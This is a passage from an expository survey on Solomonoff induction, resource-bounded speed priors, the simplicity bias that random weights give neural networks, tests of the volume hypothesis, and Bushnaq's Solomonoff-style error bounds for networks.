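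Two computable predictors can disagree more and more as they see the same data. For example, one might treat each bit as a fair coin flip, while the other gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to the sequence of all zeros. After 20 zeros, the second gives a probability of 99.9999% to zeros continuing forever, and the first still gives this a probability of zero. More zeros increase the disagreement, and the second predictor gave an endless run of zeros a probability of 1/2 from the start. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. They proved that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another excludes, the first must also give positive probability to the two reaching maximal disagreement as they see the same data.

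Defenders could restore convergence by accepting only approximations that exclude exactly the same events. Neth replies that all of these approximations would then exclude some computable sequence in advance, although Solomonoff's prior was meant to assume nothing beyond computability.

They could also say that M is their real prior and that the approximations are just tools for working out what it implies. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that a person or a machine can hold a prior it cannot compute. A physical system can probably represent and act on only computable priors.

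The convergence theorem gives a partial answer. If two mixtures both give positive weight to the source that generates the data, both converge to its probabilities and therefore to each other. Two approximations that include every fast program would agree in the long run on any source that a fast program can describe. That may be enough in practice, but it depends on an assumption about which sources occur. Neth concludes that convergence always needs shared assumptions of this kind. This is a problem for anyone who wanted an objective prior, but not for people who already regard a prior as a statement of personal belief.

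### What counts as an approximation

Sterkenburg's objection that every computable method approximates some universal prior rests on a construction that works even for absurd methods. One example is a predictor that expects every pattern to break at the next symbol. A machine can run this predictor when its input starts with 0, pass the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine when the input starts with a million ones, and print nothing otherwise. This machine is universal, but a search limited to programs shorter than a million bits will find only the absurd predictor, which therefore counts as a finite approximation of the machine's prior. The approximations do converge to a universal prior as the length limit rises.

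Sterkenburg applies this to two claims. The first is that machine learning is progressing towards Solomonoff's ideal, a description that would fit any collection of methods. The second is that researchers should try to get closer to the ideal. Sterkenburg thinks this advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Weighting them by simplicity adds nothing definite, because every predictor favours strings that are short in some code.

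In 1997, Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction, while accepting that nobody could compute it. An unreachable standard can still be useful if we can use it to measure how far short a method falls. Ebtekar and colleagues use M^q, the universal prior with background information, as such a baseline. They also suggest that general-purpose systems aim for the regret bound of M^q, at least against competitors that need far less computation.

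This suggestion avoids the emptiness objection because it specifies the competitors. For example, it might claim that a learner's loss never exceeds that of any Python program under 1,000 bits that takes less than a second per symbol by more than 500 bits. The absurd predictor fails this test as soon as the data settle into a simple pattern. A claim of closeness to M that doesn't specify the competitors and the margin is much weaker. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that even a small average error in the approximation can lead to a worst-case loss that grows nearly as fast as 2 to the power K(μ).

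### What survives under a time limit

Resource-bounded theories make such claims precise by charging programs for the time they take. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant that gives x the probability

S(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ / t(p, x), summed over all minimal programs p for x,

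where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit of code.

The speed prior changes the odds between the 20-bit program A and the 25-bit program B. Suppose A takes n² steps to print n observations and B takes n. After 1,000 observations, A has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ divided by a million and B has 2⁻²⁵ divided by a thousand, so the odds are about 31 to 1 in favour of B. Under M, the odds would stay at 32 to 1 in favour of A, because both programs have predicted every observation correctly. Under the speed prior, they shift towards B as A's running time grows. Filan and colleagues prove that in the long run only the fastest programs for a sequence contribute to its probability.

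The regret bound holds in a weaker form. If an l-bit program prints a sequence in nᵏ steps, then S gives the first n symbols a probability of at least 2⁻ˡ/nᵏ, so its total log loss is at most l + k log₂ n. For a 100-bit program that takes n² steps, the bound after a million symbols is about 140 bits, compared with 100 for M. Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of n steps. On such a source, the expected log loss of S exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by an amount that grows only like log n.

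Schmidhuber's original version in effect counts a program's length twice. A typical string of n fair coin flips needs a program of about n bits, so the double counting adds about n bits of loss and the proof fails. Filan and colleagues leave open how well this version predicts random sources.

| Prior | Sources covered | Bound on excess log loss | Time to compute its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | all computable sources | constant | no program can do it |
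| Variant by Filan and colleagues | sources estimable in polynomial time | grows like log n | at most doubly exponential, but not polynomial |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time | grows like log n | at most exponential, but not polynomial |

By Putnam's argument, neither speed prior runs in polynomial time. If one did, a program could also compute the diagonal sequence against it in polynomial time. The predictor would get every bit of that sequence wrong, but its loss bound allows only a logarithmic number of errors. More generally, a predictor that learns everything in a class of this kind must lie outside the class.

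Fixing the time limit in advance gives a faster method with a narrower guarantee. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk constructed a polynomial-time predictor for sources that stay within a chosen polynomial time limit and use a small amount of program code. It is not guaranteed to learn sources that take longer. At the other extreme, *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) compares its predictor with all primitive recursive predictors, roughly those in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. This class includes methods far too slow to run, and the paper separates its predictor from each member.

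*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that dominance itself can survive a time limit. For any suitable limit, it constructs a distribution that can be sampled in polynomial time and dominates every source that can be sampled within the limit. If K is the length of the shortest program that samples a source in time, the distribution's code length for any data exceeds the source's by at most K + 2 log₂ K bits plus a constant. For K = 100, that is about 113 bits plus the constant.

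Sampling from the universal distribution M is easier than predicting with it, because a predictor needs samples that continue the data already seen. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast program can draw these. For example, a pseudorandom generator expands a secret key of, say, 100 bits into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. M loses at most about 100 bits plus the length of the generator's code over the whole string, because one of its programs contains the key. A fast predictor must keep losing almost one bit per symbol, because doing noticeably better would distinguish the string from coin flips.

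Voitovych and colleagues therefore set their learner an easier task. An unknown process generates T points, and the learner predicts a yes-or-no label for each. The learner is given a class of labelling rules that contains the correct one, and a subroutine that finds a rule to fit given examples. The class has VC dimension d, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For fixed d, the learner runs in polynomial time, and its expected number of errors is at most about d log T + d K² 2ᴷ, up to a constant factor. With exponential time, the second term falls to d K. For d = 1 and K = 20, the second term is about 419 million for the fast learner and 20 for the slow one, so the fast learner's guarantee is useless until T reaches hundreds of millions. The guarantee is also universal only over the processes that generate the points, so somebody still has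 to supply the learner's bias towards certain labelling rules.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) reaches a more favourable result under an assumption from complexity theory. For most inputs, a time-bounded version of Solomonoff's method can sample continuations in polynomial time. The method splits the past into an earlier part, which programs can read as advice, and a later part, which their output has to match before it continues. If programs could read the whole past as advice, their output would not be guaranteed to extrapolate it.

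Limited computation also changes what counts as information in the data. A pseudorandom string has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program prints it, but a learner that can't find that program has to treat the string as noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls such content time-bounded entropy and separates it from epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract. Transforming data with a short deterministic program adds almost no information for an unlimited learner, but a limited learner may gain a great deal because the computation has already been done. The paper's estimates of epiplexity track how well models do on later tasks, and it proposes the measure as a guide to choosing or generating training data.

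## The prior that a network's architecture puts on functions

Random weights in a neural network define a prior over functions, much as random bits fed to a universal machine define M. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute some function, and many settings can compute the same one. A function's prior probability is the probability that a random setting computes it. The architecture and the distribution of the weights alone determine this probability, before any training.

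### How random weights favour some functions

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) define the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with them.

A single artificial neuron shows how uneven this map can be. Suppose the neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. With twelve of them the neuron always outputs 0, and with four it always outputs 1. Eleven other functions, including "and" and "or", have one setting each, and the other three of the 16 possible functions have none. If all settings are equally likely, the function that is always 0 has a prior probability of 12/27, or 44%, compared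 with 1/16 under a uniform prior over functions.

This prior can generalise. Suppose the output is 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and we want to predict the output for (1, 0). Four of the 16 functions fit the data, and two of them output 0 for (1, 0). But 14 settings of the neuron fit, and 13 of those output 0 for (1, 0). If we draw settings at random until one fits, we will predict 0 with 93% probability, although the search has no built-in bias towards simple functions.

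Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the prior of a larger network, with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions had been equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been less than one in a quintillion.

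Instead, some functions appeared again and again. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7 r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. The most common function therefore had a probability of about 1.1%, and the thousandth about 0.001%. If the formula holds for all functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though at most ten of those orders can be observed directly in ten billion draws. Different weight distributions gave nearly the same curve of probability against rank.

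The functions with high probability were all simple by a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind ZIP files. The measure treats a function as a string of its 128 outputs in a fixed order and splits the string, from left to right, into phrases, each the shortest that has not appeared before. More phrases mean higher complexity. The string 010101… splits into only three phrases however long it is, while a long string of coin flips splits into many.

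### A bound for maps that are not universal

The experiment had a theoretical motivation. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, had argued that many maps favour simple outputs when their inputs are random. They started from Levin's coding theorem, which applies to a universal machine whose programs mark their own end. If P(x) is the probability that a random program outputs x, then

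2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where c does not depend on x. The lower bound holds because the shortest program for x already contributes 2^(−K(x)). The upper bound is harder to prove, and it means that all the longer programs for x together add at most a constant factor.

A network is not a universal machine, since it does a fixed amount of computation and always gives an answer. Dingle and colleagues showed that the upper bound survives in a weaker form for any computable map f with inputs of size n:

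1. A program that is given f and n can run the map on every input and list each output x with its probability P(x). The length of this program does not depend on x.
2. From the list, a standard code gives each output a binary codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) + 1 bits, so likely outputs get short codewords.
3. The program and the codeword together identify x. Therefore K(x | f, n), the complexity of x for someone who already has f and n, is at most log₂(1/P(x)) plus a constant. Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | f, n) + c).
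4. Someone who lacks f and n can add descriptions of them, so K(x) is at most K(x | f, n) + K(f) + K(n) plus a constant. Therefore P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + K(f) + K(n) + c).

K is uncomputable and the constants are unknown. Dingle and colleagues therefore replaced K with a computable estimate K̃, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and absorbed the other terms into two constants that depend on the map:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

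They offer this formula as a working assumption, not a theorem. They estimate a by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs by the largest value of K̃, and set b to zero unless sampled data suggest otherwise. The formula worked well for several maps, including one from RNA sequences to their folded shapes, in which fewer than 0.1% of the shapes accounted for half of all sequences.

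The term K(f) matters because a map with a long description can favour any output. When Dingle and colleagues used a random 32 × 32 matrix as the map, more than half the inputs again mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but those outputs were not especially simple. A matrix with a short description did favour simple outputs. The map has the same role here as the reference machine for M, and arbitrary information in either can determine which outputs are likely.

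The result is also only an upper bound, so a map can satisfy it without being biased. For example, a map that copies its n input bits to the output satisfies the inequality in step 3 but gives every output the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ. For a string of zeros, the bound is far above the true probability. Dingle and colleagues exclude this map by requiring maps to be nonlinear and to have many more inputs than outputs. Even with these requirements, the argument implies only that if some outputs are much more likely than others, the likely ones must be simple. It doesn't prove that a map is biased, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge.

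Even in biased maps, many simple outputs have low probability. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* treats an abundance of such outputs as a sign of simplicity bias. Together, though, these outputs account for only a little of the total probability. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs, and few inputs are simple. A random input therefore usually produces an output whose probability is fairly close to the bound, at least on a logarithmic scale.

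The theorem gives no useful limit for the network with seven inputs. A list of 128 bits has a complexity of at most about 128, so the bound is useful only if the description of the network takes far fewer bits than that. But 128 bits is 16 characters of text, and no ordinary programming language can describe the network and the sampling of its weights in 16 characters. The inequality in step 4 therefore allows any distribution over functions. This network's bias towards compressible functions is an experimental finding that the theory suggested but did not prove.

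### Why simple functions fill so much of weight space

The bound doesn't explain why a network's map from weights to functions is uneven, so researchers have looked for a cause in the architecture. Ebtekar and colleagues report a theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) about wide feedforward networks, in which signals pass through the layers without looping back. According to the theorem, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large part of the wide network's weight space.

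A simple count shows how this can happen. A network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and one output has 1,100 weights, with ten going into each hidden neuron and one coming out. Suppose each weight has one of 16 equally likely values, including zero. If three neurons are enough to compute a function, the network computes it whenever their 33 weights have the right values and the outgoing weights of the other 97 neurons are zero. The remaining 970 weights can be anything, so the function has a probability of at least 16⁻¹³⁰, or 2⁻⁵²⁰. A function that requires particular values for all 1,100 weights, apart from the order of the neurons, has a probability of only about 2⁻³⁸⁷⁵.

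This mechanism favours small networks, which Ebtekar and colleagues describe as closely related to short programs but not quite the same. A small network can encode a small circuit of logic gates. But a feedforward network has no loops, so to represent a short program that repeats an operation a million times, it may need about a million copies of that operation. M would still give the program a high weight, but a prior based on circuit size would generally give it a very low one, much lower than even the speed prior would.

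Arthur Jacot has proposed a different mechanism, which Ebtekar and colleagues also describe. It concerns residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Under certain assumptions, one norm of the weights (a measure of their overall size) is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function as the network. A training method that kept this norm low would favour small circuits even if they filled little of weight space. It isn't clear whether practical methods keep it low.

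### Changing the strength of the bias

If networks generalise because of their prior, weakening the bias in the prior should make them generalise worse. Most earlier studies couldn't test this because they had no way to change the bias much. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way using neurons that apply the tanh function, which maps any number to one between −1 and 1.

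The network again had seven yes-or-no inputs, but now ten layers of 40 neurons. The researchers drew its weights from a bell curve and varied the curve's spread, σ_w. A wide spread pushes many neurons to their extreme outputs, and small differences between inputs grow from one layer to the next. This is called the chaotic regime, and smaller weights give the ordered regime. For each spread, the researchers drew 100 million settings of the weights and compared each function's frequency with its Lempel-Ziv complexity.

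At σ_w = 1, a function's prior probability fell roughly as 2^(−K̃). The bias weakened as σ_w increased, but at σ_w = 8 the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

Even a factor of 10²⁵ may not be enough to make the prior favour simple functions overall, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has probability 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. This is roughly what the researchers found at σ_w = 1. If each function instead has probability 2^(−0.8K), the total at complexity K grows as 2^(0.2K), and functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 50. At σ_w = 8, complex functions dominated the prior in this way, even though each simple function was still much more likely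 than each complex one.

The researchers trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. They used a variant of stochastic gradient descent, which bases each adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples, and picking one of them uniformly at random did no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than the one with σ_w = 8. When the researchers repeated training from 1,000 random starting points, the σ_w = 1 network most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network typically learned a more complex one. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

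The same pattern appeared when Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Tanh networks made more errors on new images as σ_w or the number of layers increased, both of which move the networks further into the chaotic regime. The advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank when the researchers replaced some training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex. They measured complexity differently here, by estimating how densely the boundaries between a network's answers are packed. These systems were too large for the full calculation they had done on the small network.

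In this experiment, σ_w also sets the initial weights, so a network might generalise badly in the chaotic regime because training goes differently there, and not because of the prior. Mingard and colleagues answer this partly by predicting the results of training without simulating it.

### Predicting trained networks from untrained ones

The prediction applies Bayes' rule to the measured prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. Averaged over training sets, its posterior probability is therefore roughly proportional to

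P(f) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs matches the target on all 64 training examples about once in 850 times. By this formula, training is as likely to produce that function as the target only if its prior probability is about 850 times the target's.

Nobody can evaluate this for all 2¹²⁸ functions, so Mingard and colleagues grouped the functions by complexity. At each level they took the five functions with the fewest errors, averaged their chances of fitting the data, and multiplied that average by the level's total prior probability. They compared the result with the complexities of the functions that 1,000 trained networks learned. The predictions followed the main trends for both values of σ_w and for targets of different complexity. Using one function or 50 at each level instead of five changed the predictions little.

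This is good evidence that the prior largely determines how complex a function the small network learns, but weaker evidence about which function it learns, because functions of equal complexity can give different outputs for the same input. In 2021 Mingard and other colleagues had compared training with Bayesian sampling more directly. They found that, for many datasets and architectures, the two methods produced individual functions with approximately the same probabilities.

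Another test, Guess and Check, replaces gradient descent with drawing random weights until the network fits the training data, as in the example with one neuron. If the networks found this way generalise about as well as those trained by gradient descent, the architecture explains most of the generalisation. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes a closely related idea, the volume hypothesis. It holds that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of regions of weight space mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces.

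The first experiments gave conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that Guess and Check generalised about as well as gradient descent. In 2024 Peleg and Hein attributed that result to details of the set-up, such as how the weights were initialised, and found that gradient descent did better, especially in wide networks. But they could use at most 32 training examples, because the number of guesses needed grows very quickly with the amount of data.

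Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from statistical physics to reach training sets of 600 examples. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. The method flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many settings of the weights have each combination of training and test accuracy. It is more likely to move to combinations that seem rare, and it refines the estimate until it visits all combinations about equally often. The final estimate gives the test accuracy of a typical network among those that fit every training example. The table gives the figures for their basic network on MNIST, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Full-batch training uses all the examples at every step, and mini-batch training uses a few at a time.

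| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Full-batch gradient descent | Mini-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The gap narrowed as the data grew, as it did in most of the other cases, which covered three architectures and two datasets. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that architecture matters more as data accumulate. They present this as a way to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used more data and mostly supported the volume hypothesis.

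Measured by the ratio of errors, the gap doesn't consistently shrink with more data. With 30 images, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. Compared with mini-batch training, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. These figures don't establish that the optimiser's contribution would disappear with more data, but the results show that the architecture alone can take a network from 10% accuracy to 75%. Mingard and colleagues distinguish between why large networks generalise at all and how to make them generalise better, and the prior explains much more about the first question than the second.

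How much the prior helps also depends on the shape of the network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves this for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. The learner has to recover a grid of numbers, the target matrix, from a limited number of measurements. It represents its guess as a product of several weight matrices. The target has low rank, meaning its rows are combinations of a few basic patterns. Gradient descent is known to do well on this task.

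As the matrices get wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing a single random setting and ignoring the data. With two matrices and no nonlinear functions, this happens because each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms. As the width grows, the entries come to behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so measuring some of them gives no information about the others. Greater depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices tends to be dominated by a single pattern, which matches a low-rank target, and Alexander and colleagues prove that with suitable scaling Guess and Check approaches perfect generalisation.

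The theorem about width is consistent with the one about narrow networks, because the count with 100 neurons relied on weights that could be exactly zero. Weights drawn from a bell curve are never exactly zero, and their small effects add up in a very wide network. Whether extra width strengthens a preference for simple functions therefore depends on the distribution of the weights and on what counts as simple.

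### From compressible functions to the universal prior

The prior that a network puts on functions resembles the one in Solomonoff induction. A prior close to 2^(−K̃) is similar in form to one close to 2⁻ᴷ, and the cancellation at σ_w = 1 has a counterpart in M, where there are at most 2ˡ programs of length l and each has weight 2⁻ˡ. Mingard and colleagues don't claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction. They call its optimality an "interesting direction to explore" and say that there may be fruitful links. In their supplementary material, which Sterkenburg quotes, they describe the resemblance as qualitative. Both approaches include all hypotheses in principle, and both give exponentially more weight to simpler ones.

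Sterkenburg accepts the experimental finding but objects to treating this prior as a stand-in for the universal one. Every prior favours objects that are short in some code, so a network whose prior follows Lempel-Ziv complexity has the bias of one particular type of compressor. Calling that compressor an approximation of K suggests a link to the optimality theorems, but those theorems hold for neither the compressor nor the network. Sterkenburg writes that identifying the bias "can only be a starting point".

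The result doesn't depend on Lempel-Ziv alone. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for it and with two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input. Dingle and colleagues had already used the Lempel-Ziv measure for RNA and other systems, so it wasn't designed to fit neural networks. This answers the objection that one can always find some code that fits a given prior. But it shows only that networks favour functions that score as simple on several basic measures of regularity, and all of these measures may differ from K in the same cases.

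A prior based on Kolmogorov complexity, K, and one that follows Lempel-Ziv complexity differ on the digits of π. Dingle and colleagues give these digits as an example of output that a short program can produce but that standard compressors treat as random, and their formula excludes maps that produce much output of this kind. A function with 20 yes-or-no inputs can be written as a list of 1,048,576 output bits. Suppose the list for one such function is the first binary digits of π, and its shortest program has 1,000 bits. The prior based on K gives this function a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, while the Lempel-Ziv prior gives it roughly 2 to the power of minus one million. The total log loss over the list is therefore about 1,000 bits under the first prior and about a million under the second.

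The digits of π are easy to compute, so limited computation doesn't make this failure unavoidable, as it does for cryptographic pseudorandom strings. A compressor's output, together with a program to unpack it, is a description of the object. K is therefore at most a constant above the compressed length, but it can be far below it. M dominates a prior based on compressed length, but the regret theorems would need that prior to dominate M.

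Small experiments can't show whether a network's prior has anything like M's guarantees. With only 2¹²⁸ possible functions, even a uniform prior has regret of at most 128 bits against any competitor, because it gives each function probability 2⁻¹²⁸. A meaningful test would need to use networks of increasing size and check whether the regret against a fixed short program stays bounded as the list of outputs grows.

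Lempel-Ziv complexity is an imperfect guide even to the network's own bias. If all the weights in a layer of a fully connected network are drawn from the same distribution, two functions that differ only by a swap of inputs are equally probable. But swapping the inputs reorders the list of outputs, which can change how well the list compresses. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity measures they tried detect different regularities, and they leave open which one best captures those of real data.

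Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that generalisation across many fields comes from "low-complexity structure shared by real-world datasets and machine learning models". This would explain how networks generalise despite the no-free-lunch theorems, since most possible targets have no such structure. Ebtekar and colleagues don't disagree, but they ask what complexity is relative to, and why one should expect the next dataset to be simple too. They object that appealing to past success leads back to the problem of learning how to learn, and prefer to measure complexity from the learner's vantage point.

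The experiments with σ_w show that the bias helps on simple targets and loses its value on complex ones, which partly answers Sterkenburg's question of which data suit it. Mingard and colleagues suggest reversing the argument to learn about the data. If networks with this bias do well on a wide range of scientific problems, those problems probably have limited complexity by a similar measure. They also expect much of the progress in large language models to come from biases that the optimiser adds during training, which measurements on random weights cannot detect.

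## Error bounds of Solomonoff's form for neural networks

The prior that an architecture puts on functions also limits how much a learner can lose by applying Bayes' rule to it. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives such a limit by adapting Solomonoff's error bound step by step until the hypotheses are settings of a network's weights instead of programs.

### From programs to weights

The first step is to adapt Solomonoff's predictor, which continues a sequence, to classification, where the learner receives an input x and predicts a label y, here 0 or 1. Bushnaq gives the machine a short routine that copies x onto the work tape, followed by a program p, and reads the output as the probability that y is 1. Every program is T bits long and has prior weight 2⁻ᵀ. Simple functions still get more weight because, as in Rathmanner and Hutter's count, a larger share of the T-bit strings begin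 with a given short program than with a given long one. The usual proof then shows that if a program of C bits generates the labels, the learner's total expected log loss exceeds that program's by at most C bits.

The second step limits time and memory by stopping the machine after t steps or when it runs out of its s memory cells. This makes the learner computable, though it still has to run 2ᵀ programs. The true source may need more resources than the machine has, so the bound compares the learner with any program that stays within the limits. Suppose a 1,000-bit program stays within them and loses 0.01 bits more per label than the true source. Over a million labels, the learner then loses at most 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000 bits more than the source. Bushnaq doesn't know why the world should contain such efficient predictors, but notes that people find them for many practical problems.

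Switching to another machine adds the length of an interpreter to the bound. The new machine also needs a constant factor more memory and a time limit of about t log t instead of t. Bushnaq expects the interpreter to be short for most machines people would consider, although Bauwens and colleagues estimated at least 10,000 bits for ordinary programming languages.

The last step replaces programs with weights. Take a network with D weights, each between −L/2 and L/2, and a uniform prior over this D-dimensional box. Choose a setting w* and a tolerance ε. Some other settings match w*, meaning that on every possible input they give each label a log probability within ε bits of the one w* gives. The cost of w* is

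C(w*, ε) = −log₂(the share of the box that the matching settings fill).

The proof resembles the one for dominance:

1. The probability that the Bayesian learner gives to all N labels is the average, over the whole box, of the probability that each setting gives them.
2. Leaving out every setting that doesn't match w* can only lower this total.
3. Each matching setting gives each label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives it. The learner's probability is therefore at least 2^(−C) × 2^(−Nε) times that of w*.

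Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total log loss exceeds that of w* by at most C(w*, ε) + Nε bits. This holds for every w* and ε, so the tightest bound on the learner's loss comes from the pair that minimises the sum of w*'s loss, C(w*, ε) and Nε. A Gaussian prior over the weights works just as well as a uniform one.

### A function that fills one part in 2⁵⁰

If the settings within 0.001 bits per label of some good function fill one part in 2⁵⁰ of the box, then over 10,000 labels a Bayesian learner loses at most 60 bits more than the function does, or 0.006 bits per label. Of those 60 bits, 50 come from the fraction of the box and 10 from the tolerance. With that fraction fixed, the bound is the same for a network with a thousand weights as for one with a billion.

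Over a million labels, the same tolerance would add 1,000 bits, so a smaller tolerance gives a better bound. The improvement depends on how fast the matching region shrinks as the tolerance decreases. If the region's share is ε⁵, which is about 2⁻⁵⁰ at ε = 0.001, the best tolerance for a million labels is about 0.000007. The function then contributes about 85 bits and the tolerance about 7, for a total of about 93 bits. In general, if the share is ε^λ, the best tolerance for N labels is proportional to 1/N, and the bound grows like λ log₂ N.

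M's regret bound is constant, but the bound for a network with real-valued weights grows slowly with the amount of data, like that of the uniform mixture over coin biases, because no single setting of the weights has positive prior probability. If the weights can take only finitely many values, the tolerance can be zero. The neuron with 27 settings computes "and" in only one of them, so the regret bound for "and" is log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, regardless of the amount of data.

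The exponent λ has a counterpart in the learning coefficient of singular learning theory (the "SLT" of Bushnaq's title), which describes Bayesian learning in models where many settings compute the same function. The coefficient measures how fast the region of low average error shrinks as the tolerance tightens. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) connects a local version of this coefficient to compression. It uses a two-part code, which describes a model and then the data with the model's help, and proves that there is such a code whose excess length on large datasets involves the coefficient.

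Singular learning theory averages errors over the distribution of the training inputs, while Bushnaq's cost requires a match on every input, which is stricter. So when w* reproduces the true source, Bushnaq's cost is at least as high as the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory. (Bushnaq guesses near the end of the post that the cost would be lower, but this contradicts the post's own definitions.) Bushnaq leaves open whether the cost follows a similar power law, and whether the sampling methods that estimate learning coefficients could measure it in real networks.

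### Inputs from a new distribution

Singular learning theory assumes that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Bushnaq's proof doesn't assume anything about how the inputs arise, so they could depend on each other, or their distribution could change halfway through. If a classifier is trained on pictures of animals outdoors and then shown animals indoors, the bound still applies, because the matching settings also match on the indoor pictures.

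This generality makes the bound larger. Suppose the settings that agree with a good function on outdoor pictures fill 2⁻⁵⁰ of the box, but those that also agree with it on indoor pictures fill only 2⁻⁸⁰. Ignoring the tolerance, the bound is 80 bits. Once outdoor pictures have eliminated everything outside the larger region, the settings that also work indoors hold only 2⁻³⁰ of the remaining weight. The learner can then lose another 30 bits on indoor pictures, which is enough for about 30 wrong answers if each loses slightly more than one bit.

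Like M's regret bound, this one doesn't limit the errors of a learner that stops updating. A learner that stops when the outdoor pictures end could misclassify indoor ones indefinitely.

Knowing something about future inputs can lower the error bound. Bushnaq gives the example of an image classifier that will never receive pictures above a certain brightness. The definition of a match can then ignore brighter pictures, which may enlarge the matching region.

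### Whether networks and programs are interchangeable

The two learners could have similar bounds and still make different predictions, or even differ in which functions are simple for them. Bushnaq therefore proposes two conjectures, one for each direction.

According to the first claim, a learner that averages over time-limited programs does nearly as well as any setting of a network's weights. Its extra loss is at most C for that setting, plus the length of a program that describes the architecture, plus terms for limited precision. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true. A program can begin with the network's code and treat its remaining bits as weights, and a share of about 2^(−C) of such programs have weights in the matching region. The machine only needs enough time and memory to run the network.

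The converse conjecture is that a Bayesian learner with a network does nearly as well as any time-limited program. Its extra loss would be the program's length plus a term for building the machine inside the network. If both conjectures held, replacing programs with a network would matter little more than changing the programming language.

Bushnaq expects the converse to fail for many architectures. The proof of the bound treats any family of functions with adjustable numbers as a network, including polynomials, and a family of polynomials can't simulate a general-purpose computer. Recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps can, but Bushnaq couldn't prove the conjecture even for those transformers. A Turing machine never reads the bits after the end of its program, so they can take any value. In a network, unused weights tend to interfere with the computation,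 and preventing this takes more weights. Bushnaq's attempts multiplied the program's length by a factor greater than one. With a factor of two, a 100-bit program would take 200 bits, and its prior weight would fall from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰⁰.

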